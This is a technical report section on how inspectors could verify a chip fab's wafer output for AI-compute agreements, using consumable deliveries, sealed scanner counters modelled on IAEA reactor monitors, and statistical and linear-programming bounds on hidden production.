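Measuring the gases in the exhaust would be a worse way to estimate output than measuring the supply. TSMC says it destroys 96 percent of its fluorinated greenhouse gases before they leave the fab. If that fell to 95 percent, emissions would rise by a quarter with no change in production.

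### Supplier deliveries

Suppliers keep their own records of what they sell, and they want to be paid for all of it. A fab that hid output would have to buy more supplies than its declared output needed, and inspectors could find the purchases in the suppliers' records without entering the cleanroom. The check would be weaker with a domestic supplier, because the state could tell it to falsify its records too, while imported supplies would leave records in another country.

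Deliveries differ from consumption because a fab holds stock. If the hypothetical fab keeps two months' supply of resist, it has 4,000 litres in store. It could run that down to one month's supply and use 2,000 litres that appear in no delivery record for the year, enough for 50,000 wafers, so inspectors would have to count the stock at the beginning and end of the year. Resist spoils within months, so a fab couldn't build up a hidden store of it for long, but it could with neon or tin.

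The American gas rules in eCFR address several of these accounting problems. They require each year's opening stock to equal the previous year's closing stock, and they make fabs account for the heel, which is the gas left in a cylinder when it is replaced. If a fab that normally replaces its cylinders with 10 percent of the gas left secretly waited until 5 percent was left, it would get 5.6 percent more gas from the same deliveries, enough for 33,000 wafers.

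Recycling creates a larger gap between chemical deliveries and chemical use. In 2025 TSMC reused about 182,000 tonnes of waste on site. Its total in-house recovery rose by 39 percent from the year before, while the number of layers it printed rose by about 20 percent. Some of the recovered material is sold to other industries, but sulfuric acid, solvents and developer can go back into chipmaking. To estimate chemical use from delivery records, an inspector would also need to know how much each recovery plant returns to the tools.

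Several buildings may also share one delivery point or gas system. The American rules allow this, but a company that supplies several fabs from one central system must show that its model can divide the gas among them. Inspectors would need the same breakdown, because an operator could declare that a research building next door used chemicals that went into hidden wafers. A meter on each branch would show how much piped gas each building uses, but it would not track resist, which comes in bottles that can be carried to any building.

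Waste contractors provide a second set of outside records. In 2025 TSMC's Taiwanese fabs sent out about 1.08 kg of waste per wafer-mask layer for off-site treatment, and its overseas fabs sent out 1.17 kg. At the Taiwanese rate, the hypothetical fab would send out about 52,000 tonnes a year. TSMC follows its waste trucks by satellite positioning and compares contractors' activities with the declared data each month. But it has stopped using waste per layer as a target, because changes in capacity and its global expansion made the measure less useful.

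Deliveries are most useful for detecting large violations. Assuming resist comes in four-litre bottles, the hypothetical fab uses 6,000 bottles a year. An extra 20,000 wafers would need 200 more bottles, which a supplier would notice, but the 240 wafers that yield 10,000 chips would need fewer than three.

### Neon and tin

The lasers in DUV scanners contain a gas mixture that is mostly neon. The mixture deteriorates as the laser fires, so the laser needs fresh gas at intervals that depend on how many pulses it has fired and how much time has passed. Inspectors might therefore try to estimate DUV exposures from neon deliveries.

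Inferring a fab's output from its neon use was easier before 2015, when a shortage pushed laser makers to cut consumption. Roman, Kanawade and colleagues, engineers at Cymer, report large savings over several years from better control of the gas, and describe a self-contained recycling unit, the XLGR 100. An earlier Cymer system, built with a gas supplier, was designed to collect and purify used neon inside the fab and supply up to about 90 percent of what several lasers need.

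Recycling at that level makes deliveries almost useless as a measure of output. A fab that recycles 90 percent of its neon buys the other 10 percent. Raising the recycled share to 91 percent would cut purchases by a tenth, so the fab could run its lasers 11 percent more without buying extra neon. Inspectors could meter the neon at each laser instead, but counting the laser's pulses would be more direct. Cymer's lasers no longer use helium to purge their optics, so a helium meter on those lasers would read zero at any level of output.

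The amount of tin an EUV source uses probably depends on how long the source is on, rather than on how many wafers it exposes. A nozzle for molten tin is hard to stop and restart, so the stream of droplets probably keeps running between wafers. Assuming droplets 30 micrometres across and a rate of 50,000 a second, a source uses about 18 grams an hour. Nine sources running all year would use 1.4 tonnes, whether they exposed 9 million wafers or 18 million.

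If the droplets stayed the same size, the planned increase to 100,000 droplets a second would double the tin used per hour. If throughput also rose from 220 to 330 wafers an hour, a scanner at full speed would use a third more tin per wafer.

### Ranking the consumables

No published study seems to have tested how well these readings measure a fab's output, so the order below rests partly on judgement. The figures for hidden wafers come from the examples above and assume that inspectors don't notice the change.

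| Rank | Reading | Change that would mislead inspectors | Wafers it could hide in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Number of resist dispenses | Moving layers to dry resist | Up to 138,000, but the new tools would be visible |
| 2 | Litres of resist at the coaters | A 10 percent smaller dispense | 67,000 |
| 3 | Developer and slurry at the tools | A 10 percent lower flow | 67,000 |
| 4 | Etch and deposition gases | A model at the limit of the US tolerance | 120,000 |
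| 5 | Ultrapure water to polishers and cleaning tools | Shorter rinses or less flow while waiting | Not known |
| 6 | Chamber-cleaning gas | Cleaning after three wafers instead of two | 300,000 |
| 7 | Site water | A return to TSMC's lowest figure per layer | 167,000 |
| 8 | Neon deliveries | One more percentage point of recycling | 67,000 |
| 9 | Tin, nitrogen and hydrogen | Using idle time on tools that are already running | Up to the fab's full spare capacity |

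The ranking doesn't follow the last column exactly, because some changes are much easier to make than others. Cleaning a chamber a third less often could ruin wafers, whereas recycling one more percentage point of neon wouldn't affect quality. Inspectors could also measure the volume of each resist dispense with a sensor on the line, which would make a 10 percent cut hard to hide. No comparable measurement would let them convert a site's water intake into a wafer count.

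Resist and developer use tracks scanner exposures most directly, because a fab normally coats and develops a wafer once for every exposure. It would give inspectors who already count wafers at the scanner a second count from a different machine, with its own sensors and failure modes. The other water, gas and chemical readings could at best reveal a large discrepancy, such as an undeclared second production line.

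## Making the meters trustworthy and finding hidden output

A wafer count is independent evidence only if the fab cannot alter it. The fab owns the machines, the building and the network that carries the data, so inspectors need to know who could have changed a reading before it reached them. They can get a count from the tool itself, from the company that supplied the tool, or from a sensor they install and calibrate themselves:

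| Source of the count | What inspectors have to trust | How the count could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's own counter | The tool's software and the fab's computers | The fab edits the log |
| Data held by the supplier | The supplier, its home government and the link out of the fab | The supplier colludes, or the fab alters the data on the way out |
| The inspectors' own sensor | The sensor's makers, its seals and its calibration | The fab blocks, bypasses or deceives the sensor |

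The tool's own counter is the most accurate and the cheapest meter, but the fab collects its data. The pulse and wafer records that suppliers hold are harder to falsify afterwards, because the fab doesn't have the only copy. But these records come from the same counter, so if the fab altered the figure before sending it, the supplier would store a false one. The supplier's engineers could reduce this risk by reading the counter directly when they service the machine.

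Governments also differ in which suppliers they trust. The Chinese government might object to relying on a Dutch company's figures for Chinese fabs, and the American government would object to relying on a Chinese company's. Inspectors can avoid that dispute by installing their own sensor, but the sensor then spends months inside the fab with no inspector present.

### The power monitor on a research reactor

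Nuclear inspectors have long relied on instruments that work in their absence. The IAEA's 2011 handbook of safeguards equipment describes dozens, most of which detect radiation. The one closest to a fab meter, the advanced thermohydraulic power monitor, measures only water. The agency uses it on large research reactors, which make neutrons for experiments but can also turn uranium into plutonium.

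Nearly all the energy from a reactor's core leaves as heat in the cooling water, so the monitor measures the water's flow and temperature:

*power = water flow × heat capacity of water × temperature rise*

A 25-megawatt reactor warms its cooling water by about 10°C at an assumed flow of 600 kilograms a second. Adding up the power over a year gives the energy produced, which limits how much plutonium the reactor could have made. This is because each fission releases about the same heat and, after one neutron sustains the chain reaction, leaves roughly one at most to make plutonium.

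*Opportunities for Process Monitoring Techniques at Delayed Access Facilities* (Curtis, Gitau and colleagues, 2013) reports that the IAEA put the smallest reactor that could make a significant quantity of plutonium (8 kg) in a year at 25 megawatts. That works out at about 0.9 grams per megawatt-day. Physics limits how high this conversion factor can go, whereas a fab's engineers can reduce the number of passes each wafer needs.

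Reid, Anzelon and Budlong-Sylvester (2016), in *Strengthening IAEA Safeguards for Research Reactors*, explain why the IAEA doesn't rely on a reactor's rated power. Many reactors have enough safety margin to run above their rating, and many normally stand idle for part of the week, so a state could raise the power or run for undeclared hours. Power monitoring puts an upper bound on plutonium production in either case. Scanners pose the same two problems, because supplier upgrades can raise their throughput and fabs can run them during hours when they would normally be idle.

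The IAEA shares equipment with operators to different degrees. For the power monitor, it puts its own thermocouples and acoustic flow meters on the operator's cooling system, and inspectors seal the cabinet. Another system connects the agency's pressure gauges to the operator's measurement lines on tanks of plutonium solution. In one area that handles plutonium powder, the agency and the operator both use the operator's network of 142 neutron detectors, with added authentication to validate the results. A fab could similarly let an outside party install a sensor at the scanner, connect to its resist line, or use a counter the fab owns.

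The IAEA's *Verifying the Research* (2019) explains that once inspectors know how much plutonium a reactor has produced, they can adjust how often they visit, which saves time for operators as well as inspectors.

### How accurate the reactor monitors are

The IAEA handbook gives no accuracy figure for the power monitor. Heat measurements at research reactors commonly have errors of about 5 percent, and most of that error usually comes from measuring the temperature difference. If the water warms by 10°C, a half-degree error in that difference is 5 percent. At half power the water warms by only 5°C, so the same error is 10 percent.

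Flow meters add a smaller error, and deposits inside them can make their readings drift. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Crossflow, an ultrasonic flow meter, was tested in seven laboratories and agreed with each laboratory's instruments to within that laboratory's uncertainty.

A 5 percent error is tolerable for a reactor. At 25 megawatts, it amounts to 0.4 kg of plutonium a year. By the alarm test used earlier, inspectors would reliably detect an excess of about 1.3 kg, far below the 8 kg they are looking for. At the hypothetical fab, the same error amounts to 30,000 wafers, 125 times the 240 that yield 10,000 chips. The reactor monitor is therefore a good precedent for installing and protecting a meter, but a fab needs a much more accurate one.

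Dowdy, Robba and colleagues (1979), in *A New Instrument for the Confirmation of Declared Power Histories*, published test results for a different monitor. They were checking power stations and measured the neutrons that leak through the reactor's shielding, which rise and fall with its power. They compared the readings with the operators' records:

| Test | Length | Average difference from the operator's record |
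|---|---|---|
| Fort St. Vrain, Colorado | About a month | About 4 percent, with one reading about 20 percent off |
| Zion, first test | About 100 hours | About 0.5 percent |
| Zion, second test | A month | About 4.7 percent, with the largest gap when the plant was off load |

These figures can't show how well the instrument would catch a dishonest operator, because Dowdy and colleagues calibrated it on the power that the operator declared. If an operator declared 80 percent power while running at 100 during calibration, every later reading would be a fifth too low and would match the false records. The heat method is safer because inspectors can calibrate thermometers and flow meters in their own laboratory. Reactor operators also use heat measurements to calibrate other instruments. Jordan's research reactor calibrates its three neutron channels this way, as Lee, Seo and colleagues describe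 in *Uncertainty Evaluation for Core Thermal Power in a Research Reactor*.

### Installing a counter on a scanner

Inspectors would first choose what to measure. Dowdy and colleagues considered steam flow and the electricity sent to the grid, but judged each too indirect or too easy to defeat. They chose neutrons because plutonium production depends on them directly. The nearest equivalent in a fab is a wafer passing through the opening of a scanner.

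Curtis and colleagues propose a similar counter for plants that make uranium fuel pellets. A belt carries trays of pellets into a furnace for baking. A camera and a radiation detector at the entrance would count the trays and confirm that they held uranium. Inspectors would multiply the count by the average mass per tray and compare the result with the plant's declared throughput, finished fuel and scrap. At a scanner, a light beam across the opening could count wafers while a second sensor detected the exposure light. Where nuclear material is hard to reach, the IAEA often covers a diversion path with two devices, chosen so that no single fault or act of tampering could defeat both. The two scanner sensors would meet that standard.

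Inspectors would then have to prove that every scanner has a counter. They could walk the floor with the building plans, compare the machines with the makers' delivery records, and trace the large power cables in the subfab to see what each one feeds. The IAEA checks reactor designs in a similar way and repeats the check when the operator modifies the plant. Somebody could also pass a wafer through a scanner's service doors. On a type of reactor that refuels while running, the IAEA puts a simple yes-or-no detector on access ports outside the normal fuel route. Inspectors could put the same kind of detector on the service doors.

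Inspectors next calibrate the sensor against wafers they watch go through. If they watch *n* wafers and the sensor misses none, they can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 3 in every *n*. To rule out the sensor missing the 3,600 EUV passes needed for 240 wafers, they need to show that its miss rate is below 0.04 percent. This takes 7,500 watched wafers, or about seven and a half hours at each of the nine EUV scanners. The inspectors have to count the wafers themselves, because the fab could have altered the scanner's log.

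Seals protect the sensor, its cable and its cabinet. The IAEA uses some seals once and sends them back to headquarters for examination, while inspectors check others in place. Each seal has a unique identity so that nobody can swap in a copy. Dowdy and colleagues put the nut that held their instrument to the wall inside the instrument's case, so nobody could remove the instrument without breaking the inspectors' seal.

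The sensor would also sign its data, attaching a code that only its secret key can produce, so inspectors could detect any later change. A signature can't show that the data came from the real wafers, so inspectors also need the seals and the second sensor. Reid and colleagues also recommend the "mailbox", a safeguard that uranium plants already use. A fab would enter each day's operations and the next day's plans into a system that only the inspectors could read. The fab could still enter false information, but it could not change it after learning what the inspectors had found.

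### Outages and changes to the tools

Instruments fail for ordinary reasons. The first test at Zion ended when the monitor's battery ran out because the wall socket it was plugged into was dead. The final version of the monitor could run for 18 hours on its battery and recorded the time of every power cut. The IAEA tests its unattended systems with simulated signals for at least 90 days before installing them, to find early failures while the equipment is still easy to reach.

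To get an upper bound on output, inspectors would have to assume that an unobserved scanner ran at full speed, making 220 EUV passes an hour instead of the usual 114. Each hour without data would therefore add about seven wafers to the bound. If each of the nine EUV sensors failed for 0.1 percent of the year, or less than nine hours, the bound would rise by about 560 wafers. An hour without data from one sensor adds much less if a second sensor, or the counter at the coater, was still working.

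Calibrations can also become inaccurate over time. During the month-long test at Zion, the neutron reading rose by about 5 percent at constant power because the fuel burned unevenly. A wafer counter shouldn't drift like that, but a scanner upgrade could change the light pattern that the second sensor looks for. The fab would have to announce each upgrade, and inspectors would watch wafers before and after it. If only one sensor's count changed, the cause would probably be the sensor rather than a change in output.

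Unattended sensors also cover the time between the announcement of an inspection and the inspectors' arrival. Curtis and colleagues note that the IAEA must normally give at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection, although agreements can allow some without notice. A fab could use a day to stop a hidden run and move the carriers, but the sensors would already have counted the earlier passes.

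Curtis and colleagues expected the cost to discourage wider use of such monitoring at the three kinds of nuclear facility they studied. Cost matters less for fabs, because fewer than 20 leading-edge plants with 38 scanners each would need fewer than 800 installations. The technology is a bigger obstacle. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list analog sensors and tamper-proof enclosures for data centres among the problems that still need research, and they expect states to be able to circumvent such devices until there is substantial progress. Sensors in a fab would also have to withstand a state's attempts to circumvent them.

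### Counting wafers without revealing recipes

A fab would have good reason to refuse to hand over raw traces. They would reveal the pulse timing of its scanners and the load signature of each etcher, which shows how many steps a recipe has, how long each lasts and how much power it uses. Chipmakers spend years tuning these numbers, and some inspectors might be citizens of a country whose chipmakers want to catch up.

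States have accepted intrusive disclosures before. Baker notes that nearly all of them agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. But a rival could use an etch recipe directly, while knowing where a base is wouldn't help it build a better weapon. Baker concludes that AI agreements need privacy-preserving inspection methods, developed in advance.

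The obvious method for a fab is to process the data on site and release only counts. A sealed computer beside each scanner would recognise the pattern of each exposure pass and add one to a total, without releasing the trace. This would reduce the about 27,400 pulses in a DUV pass to a single count. With one total per scanner, the fab would release 38 numbers a month.

The IAEA already withholds detail in this way at some uranium enrichment plants. Its continuous enrichment monitor measures the gas in the pipes but gives inspectors only a yes-or-no answer on whether the uranium is still low-enriched. It reports twice a day and raises an alarm if it can't confirm the answer or develops a fault.

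Counts still reveal some things. If the hypothetical fab's counters show 9 million EUV passes and 39 million others in a year, anyone who knows it made 600,000 wafers can work out that each takes 15 EUV passes. Analysts already estimate that figure for TSMC's processes, so the leak is small compared with a recipe. The monthly totals are probably more sensitive, because they would show customers and investors how busy the plant was and rivals how fast a new process was growing. The inspectorate could keep them confidential, or the sealed computer could report only whether output was within the agreed limit. But a yes-or-no answer would make errors harder to correct. If inspectors later learned that a wafer took 76 passes instead of 80, they would need the stored counts to redo the calculation.

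Each side also has to trust the computer. The inspectors worry that it undercounts, and the fab worries that it sends out other data besides the counts. Signing the monthly message without encrypting it would help both, because the fab could read every number before it left but could not change any without detection. The message could then be encrypted for transmission to keep outsiders from reading it, as the IAEA does with its remote data.

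Both sides would also want to examine the hardware. Suppose they jointly order 50 identical units, open 12 chosen at random and install the other 38. If somebody had doctored five of the 50, opening 12 would have a 76 percent chance of uncovering at least one. If only one were doctored, the chance would be 24 percent. That one unit could hide a violation, so inspectors would still have to test the installed units with wafers they had counted themselves.

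Resolving a dispute would require the original traces, which the computer could store on site, encrypted and sealed by both sides. The parties could then rerun the analysis together. Baker and colleagues propose something similar for data centres, with small "trusted clusters" of computers that both sides can physically secure. Nobody has shown that such a system would withstand a determined state.

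### Wafers outside the metered boundary

Even a perfect counter misses wafers processed on a machine that has no counter. Nuclear inspections have had a similar problem. Baker describes how the older IAEA system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and how Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections. Parts of a single site can also go undeclared. Reid and colleagues report that some states left hot cells, the shielded rooms in which workers can handle spent fuel, out of their reactor declarations because the cells supposedly had nothing to do with nuclear material.

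The overhead track between two SMIC buildings raises this problem for fabs. Patel and colleagues report that one building is on the US Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers can sell to it, while the other can import equipment because it supposedly runs only older processes. They argue that the track makes the two cleanrooms effectively one fab, so tools sold to the unlisted building can work on wafers from the listed one. They advocate tighter controls and don't document any wafer making the trip, but their argument doesn't depend on proof of past cheating, because the track makes such transfers possible and they can't be detected under a rule that treats the buildings separately.

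They also point to a company near Shenzhen that builds its cleanroom across the street from a listed chipmaker, and they note that a supplier can deliver tools to a warehouse and someone can later move them to any fab. Inspectors would therefore have to draw the boundary around every building that can exchange wafers, whoever owns it on paper, and review that boundary when a new building goes up next door.

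If a neighbour stayed outside the boundary, inspectors could count the carriers crossing to and from it. Suppose the hypothetical fab sent 6,000 hidden wafers next door in 240 carriers for their 65 DUV passes. Because the EUV layers lie between DUV layers, each carrier might cross the track up to 30 times, for a total of up to 7,200 crossings a year. The IAEA already has a detector that counts spent fuel bundles and records which way each one is moving, even when two move together. A counter on the track would also need to record direction, because otherwise carriers that crossed and returned would look like twice as many wafers.

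Undeclared tools inside the building are harder to find by meter. A hidden line making 20,000 wafers would add between 1 and 3 percent to the site's electricity use, depending on how much idle load its tools added. If the line had been running since before the first calibration, the baseline would already include its consumption. Inspectors would have to rely on walking the floor and checking delivery records.

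### Signs that hidden output leaves in other meters

Most ways of hiding wafers change one reading and leave another unchanged. The table shows the sign that 6,000 hidden wafers a year would leave at the hypothetical fab:

| Concealment | Sign in another meter |
|---|---|
| A neighbouring building prints the DUV layers | EUV passes rise 1 percent while DUV passes stay the same |
| The fab books products as test wafers | About 120,000 polishing steps on wafers that supposedly never became products |
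| The fab books products as scrap | 780 kg of wafers missing from the scrap store |
| The fab declares 80 passes per wafer but uses 79.2 | Polishing steps rise 1 percent while scanner passes stay the same |
| The fab wastes electricity during calibration, then stops | 480,000 more scanner passes with no rise in electricity use |

Test wafers usually go through only part of the process, which helps distinguish them from product wafers. A wafer used to check a scanner's focus, for example, needs exposure but no polishing. A product wafer needs all 80 exposures, 15 of them EUV, and about 20 polishing steps, so "test wafers" with that pattern are probably products. A fab might reply that it was testing the complete process, which honest fabs sometimes do. Inspectors could then ask to see the finished test wafers or to watch the fab destroy them.

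Scrap is easier to verify because the fab should still have it. Inspectors could count the scrapped wafers, read their engraved codes and check how many layers each one has. A fab that sold good wafers and stored blanks as scrap would fail the layer check. It could substitute bad wafers that it had really made, but making them would take exposures and polishing, which would raise the metered counts.

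Detecting a misdeclared layer count requires a meter whose conversion factor doesn't depend on the number of layers. Counting resist dispenses would not help, because that count follows the exposures and would be consistent with the false declaration. A polishing count is better because the number of polishing steps can stay the same when the fab removes an exposure. To defeat this check, the fab would have to remove polishing steps in the same proportion, which would mean redesigning more of the process. A count at a step that every wafer goes through once, such as the engraving of its code, is better still.

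A shifted baseline can hide extra output only on meters with a large fixed load. If the fab wasted 2 percent of its electricity while the inspectors were calibrating, it could later use that electricity to make about 40,000 extra wafers with no change on the site meter. The scanner counters would still rise by nearly 7 percent, because the waste during calibration added no exposures to their baseline. Inspectors could also catch the waste by repeating the calibration without warning.

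A 1 percent change is useful evidence only if the readings are accurate enough to show it. Ordinary variation in rework could hide a 1 percent rise in EUV passes, and nobody has measured how steady polishing counts are. A fab that was careful about hiding output would also choose changes that kept several meters consistent, but more of its engineers and operators would then have to know about the scheme. Baker and colleagues suggest whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as separate ways to verify AI agreements. Both have precedents and need little new technology, but they depend on the people who know being willing to talk.

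## Combining the meters into one bound

Inspectors who read several meters get several estimates of the same output, and they need one figure to compare with the declaration. If the errors are accidental, they can average the estimates. If the fab may be introducing errors to hide wafers, they need the largest output consistent with all the readings.

### Averaging honest readings

Suppose inspectors estimate the hypothetical fab's yearly output from the electricity of its process tools, the busy hours of its etchers, and its resist deliveries, each with a standard error of 3 percent. If the three errors are independent, the best average gives each estimate *x* a weight proportional to 1/σ²:

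*combined estimate = Σ(xᵢ ÷ σᵢ²) ÷ Σ(1 ÷ σᵢ²)*

*combined error = 1 ÷ √Σ(1 ÷ σᵢ²)*

Three errors of 3 percent then combine to 1.7 percent. But the errors are unlikely to be independent. If the fab reprints more layers or runs more test wafers, it uses more electricity, more etch hours and more resist, and all three estimates rise although output hasn't changed. If ρ is the correlation between any two of the errors, *n* equally good meters give:

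*combined error = σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n)*

With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the three meters give a combined error of about 2.4 percent instead of 1.7. Ten such meters would give 2.2 percent, and adding more could not bring it below 2.1. *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (2016) explains this limit by splitting each error into a part specific to one measurement, which averaging reduces, and a part shared by all of them, which it does not.

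When the meters differ in quality, a strong correlation between their errors can push the combined estimate outside the range of the individual estimates. The standard method is the best linear unbiased estimate (BLUE), the weighted average with the smallest possible variance. Suppose a scanner count has an error of 1 percent, a count of resist dispenses has an error of 2 percent, and the errors have a correlation of 0.8 because both estimates depend on the number of passes per wafer. The BLUE weights are then 1.33 for the scanner count and −0.33 for the resist count. If the scanner count gives 600,000 wafers and the resist count gives 612,000, the combined estimate is 596,000, which is lower than both.

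According to *Combining parameter values or p-values* (2017), the combined estimate falls outside the range of the two measurements whenever their correlation exceeds the smaller error divided by the larger one. Such an estimate is mathematically correct, but it is so sensitive to the assumed errors and correlations that combining the measurements may not be sensible. If resist then has a negative weight, a dishonest fab could also lower the inspectors' estimate by dispensing extra resist and throwing it away.

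Valassi and Chierici (2013) show in *Information and treatment of unknown correlations in the combination of measurements* that assuming fully correlated errors isn't cautious, because it can understate the combined error. Once a weight has turned negative, a higher assumed correlation makes the calculated error smaller. In the scanner and resist example, the combined error is 1 percent at a correlation of 0.5, 0.9 percent at 0.8, and zero at 1.

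Real fab data can also produce negative weights. From 2021 to 2025, the standard deviation of TSMC's electricity use per wafer-mask layer was 19 percent of the average, and for water use per layer it was 15 percent. The two usage rates had a correlation of 0.98, because both rose when the fabs were underused and new buildings were starting up. BLUE would multiply the water estimate by about 3, subtract about twice the electricity estimate, and put the combined error at 10 percent. That error figure is unreliable because the correlation comes from only five years of data. Inspectors would do better to rule out negative weights, which here means using the water meter alone.

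### The largest output the readings allow

Inspectors can combine the meters by calculating the most wafers the fab could have made without contradicting any of them. They can do this with linear programming, which planners also use to spread work over a fab's tools. Averaging the meters' estimates assumes that errors are equally likely to be high or low, but a fab that is hiding wafers will choose errors that make its output look smaller.

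The variables are the numbers of wafers made by each possible route, where a route is a complete sequence of process steps. If *xᵣ* is the number of wafers made by route *r* and *D* is the declared output:

*maximise Σᵣ xᵣ − D*

*subject to Σᵣ aₘᵣ xᵣ ≤ Rₘ(1 + εₘ) − Vₘ for every meter m, and xᵣ ≥ 0*

*Rₘ* is the reading of meter *m*, and *εₘ* is the fraction by which it might read low. *aₘᵣ* is how much of the metered quantity one wafer needs on route *r*. *Vₘ* is the part of the reading that inspectors have verified came from something other than production, such as test wafers or an idle load.

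Listing whole routes keeps the problem linear. If the passes per wafer were a variable, the constraints would multiply two unknowns. Listing whole routes also prevents the calculation from combining savings that no single process could achieve together.

For a small case, suppose the hypothetical fab might use two routes. One is the route it declares. The other, a lean route, replaces five of the 80 exposures with extra film and etch steps, as self-aligned patterning does. All the numbers are assumed:

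| Quantity | Needed per wafer, declared route | Needed per wafer, lean route | Most that could have gone to production |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV passes | 15 | 14 | 9.2 million |
| Other passes | 65 | 61 | 40 million |
| Etch steps | 100 | 104 | 63.1 million |

The fab really needs 9 million EUV passes and 39 million others for its 600,000 wafers. The rest are reprints and test exposures that the inspectors couldn't confirm. The etch total is what the etchers could have done in their metered hours at 90 wafer-steps an hour. With *x* wafers on the declared route and *y* on the lean one, the programme is:

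*maximise x + y − 600,000*

*15x + 14y ≤ 9.2 million*

*65x + 61y ≤ 40 million*

*100x + 104y ≤ 63.1 million*

*x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0*

The solution is 458,750 wafers on the declared route and 165,625 on the lean one. The total is about 624,400, so the largest undeclared output is 24,400 wafers, or about a million working chips.

Each reading alone gives a higher bound. The EUV count allows 657,000 wafers, the other passes 656,000, and the etch hours 631,000. The combined bound is lower because the lean route uses fewer exposures but needs more etching, so the fab can't use it for every wafer.

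No other mixture does better, because adding 0.025 times the EUV constraint to 0.00625 times the etch constraint gives *x* + *y* ≤ 230,000 + 394,375 = 624,375.

The two multipliers, called shadow prices, also show which number is most worth checking. Lowering the etch limit by 1 percent would cut the bound by about 3,900 wafers, and lowering the EUV limit by 1 percent would cut it by 2,300. A slightly better count of the other passes would not change the bound.

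Inspectors can use the same multipliers to test a route that is not on their list. A wafer that needed 14 EUV passes and only 100 etch steps would score 14 × 0.025 + 100 × 0.00625 = 0.975. Any score below 1 means that the new route could raise the bound, and this one would raise it to 631,000 if it also needed 61 other passes. The bound therefore depends on how complete the inspectors' list of routes is. It also depends on their figure for the fastest tool speed. If the etchers could do 100 wafer-steps an hour instead of 90, the etch limit would no longer matter and the bound would be 656,000.

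Adding a meter to the linear programme can never raise the bound, but adding one to an average can make the average worse if the inspectors misjudge that meter's error. Inspectors can also require the total to be at least the number of finished wafers they counted leaving the building. If the programme then has no solution, either a number is wrong or somebody has tampered with a meter.

### An error budget for three kinds of access

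The table below assigns an error to each input for the hypothetical fab. Published data support only the errors for site meters. The errors for submeters, supplier deliveries and exposure counters are assumptions, because there seem to be no published figures for how accurately these measure a fab's output.

| Access | Input | Error in output | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site meters only | Electricity per layer | 19 percent | Spread of TSMC's figures, 2021 to 2025 |
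| Site meters only | Water per layer | 15 percent | The same |
| Tool-group meters and deliveries | Electricity of the process tools | 3 percent | Assumed 2 percent variation in the reading, 32 percent of it fixed load |
| Tool-group meters and deliveries | Busy hours | 3 percent | Assumed |
| Tool-group meters and deliveries | Resist deliveries | 3 percent | Assumed, including changes in stock |
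| Scanner counters | Number of passes | 0.1 percent | Assumed, mostly sensor outages |
| Scanner counters | Passes per wafer | 0.5 percent | Assumed, 0.4 of a pass in 80 |
| Scanner counters | Passes on test wafers | 0.5 percent | Assumed, a tenth of the 2.5 million |
| Scanner counters | Rework rate | 0.25 percent | Calculated from 40 watched batches |
| Scanner counters | Work in unfinished wafers | 0.25 percent | Assumed, equal to 1,500 finished wafers |

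The rework figure assumes that a printing fault spoils a whole batch at once. Forty batches going through 80 layers give 3,200 chances of a fault. At a 2 percent rate, inspectors would see 64 batch reprints, give or take eight, which would determine the rate to within 0.25 percentage points.

The next table shows calculations from these inputs for a fab that declares 600,000 wafers a year, not measurements. The detectable excess is 3.29 times the combined error, as in the earlier alarm test.

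| Access | Combined error | Smallest excess reliably detected, wafers a year | The same in working chips | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site meters only | 14.6 percent | 288,000 | 12.1 million | Changes in water use per layer |
| Tool-group meters and deliveries | 2.4 percent | 48,000 | 2.0 million | The shared error, from the processing each wafer needs |
| Scanner counters, with passes per wafer checked | 0.8 percent | 15,700 | 660,000 | Passes per wafer and test wafers, equally |

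With site meters alone, the detectable excess is larger than the fab's entire spare capacity of 240,000 wafers a year, so the fab could run at full capacity and probably not set off the alarm. Checking that a plant has the capacity it claims, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, would give a tighter limit than these meters do. Using a conversion factor from other fabs would make the detectable excess even larger, since the standard deviation of energy use per unit of output in Pillai's survey was 45 percent of the average. If inspectors could calibrate the electricity meter against a known output at this fab, the detectable excess would fall to the 76,000 wafers calculated earlier, but they would need access to the fab to do that.

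Tool-group meters would give a much tighter bound, but few fabs have them. *Energy-Efficient Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hopf, Ismail and colleagues, 2022) reports that energy sensors on machines are rare and that companies often have consumption data only for whole buildings. Inspectors would usually have to install the meters themselves.

Nearly all of the error in the scanner-counter estimate comes from converting counts into wafer output. Counters that never missed a wafer would lower the detectable excess by only about 100 wafers. Halving the errors in the estimates of passes per wafer and test wafers would lower it to about 10,000 wafers.

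Once the scanners have counters, averaging in the other meters hardly improves the estimate. Even if the tool-group estimate were independent of the scanner count, combining the two would lower the detectable excess only from 15,700 to 15,000 wafers. The main reason to keep the other meters is that they add constraints to the linear programme, and a dishonest fab would have to satisfy all of them at once. For such a fab, the relevant figure is the 24,400 wafers from the small case, or 56,000 if the inspectors are wrong about the etch rate.

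### A change of products, a ramp and a slow year

The budget assumes a steady year with one product. Three ordinary changes would upset it.

Suppose the fab moves 200,000 of its 600,000 wafers to a simpler chip that takes 60 passes, ten of them EUV. The total falls to 44 million passes, and inspectors who still divided by 80 would estimate 550,000 wafers. Estimates from resist deliveries would be wrong by about as much. Separate counts of EUV and other passes correct the error if the inspectors know both recipes:

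*wafers = 0.05 × other passes − 0.15 × EUV passes*

This gives 1.8 million minus 1.2 million, or 600,000. But subtracting two large numbers magnifies the relative error. Independent errors of 0.5 percent in each count would put the answer off by about 10,800 wafers, so the smallest detectable excess would be about 36,000, more than twice the figure for a single product.

When a fab ramps up production, its stock of unfinished wafers grows. If it went steadily from 30,000 to 50,000 starts a month over a year, the stock would grow from about 90,000 to 150,000 wafers. The additional 60,000, half finished on average, would contain as much processing as 30,000 finished wafers. Unless inspectors counted the stock, scanner counts would overstate finished output by 30,000 wafers, nearly twice the excess the inspectors are trying to detect.

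Electricity use per layer also changes quickly during a ramp, and a company's own forecast can be wrong. TSMC expected its 3 nm process to become 20 percent more energy-efficient in its second year, but it became 50 percent more efficient. Inspectors who relied on the forecast would have underestimated that year's output by a fifth.

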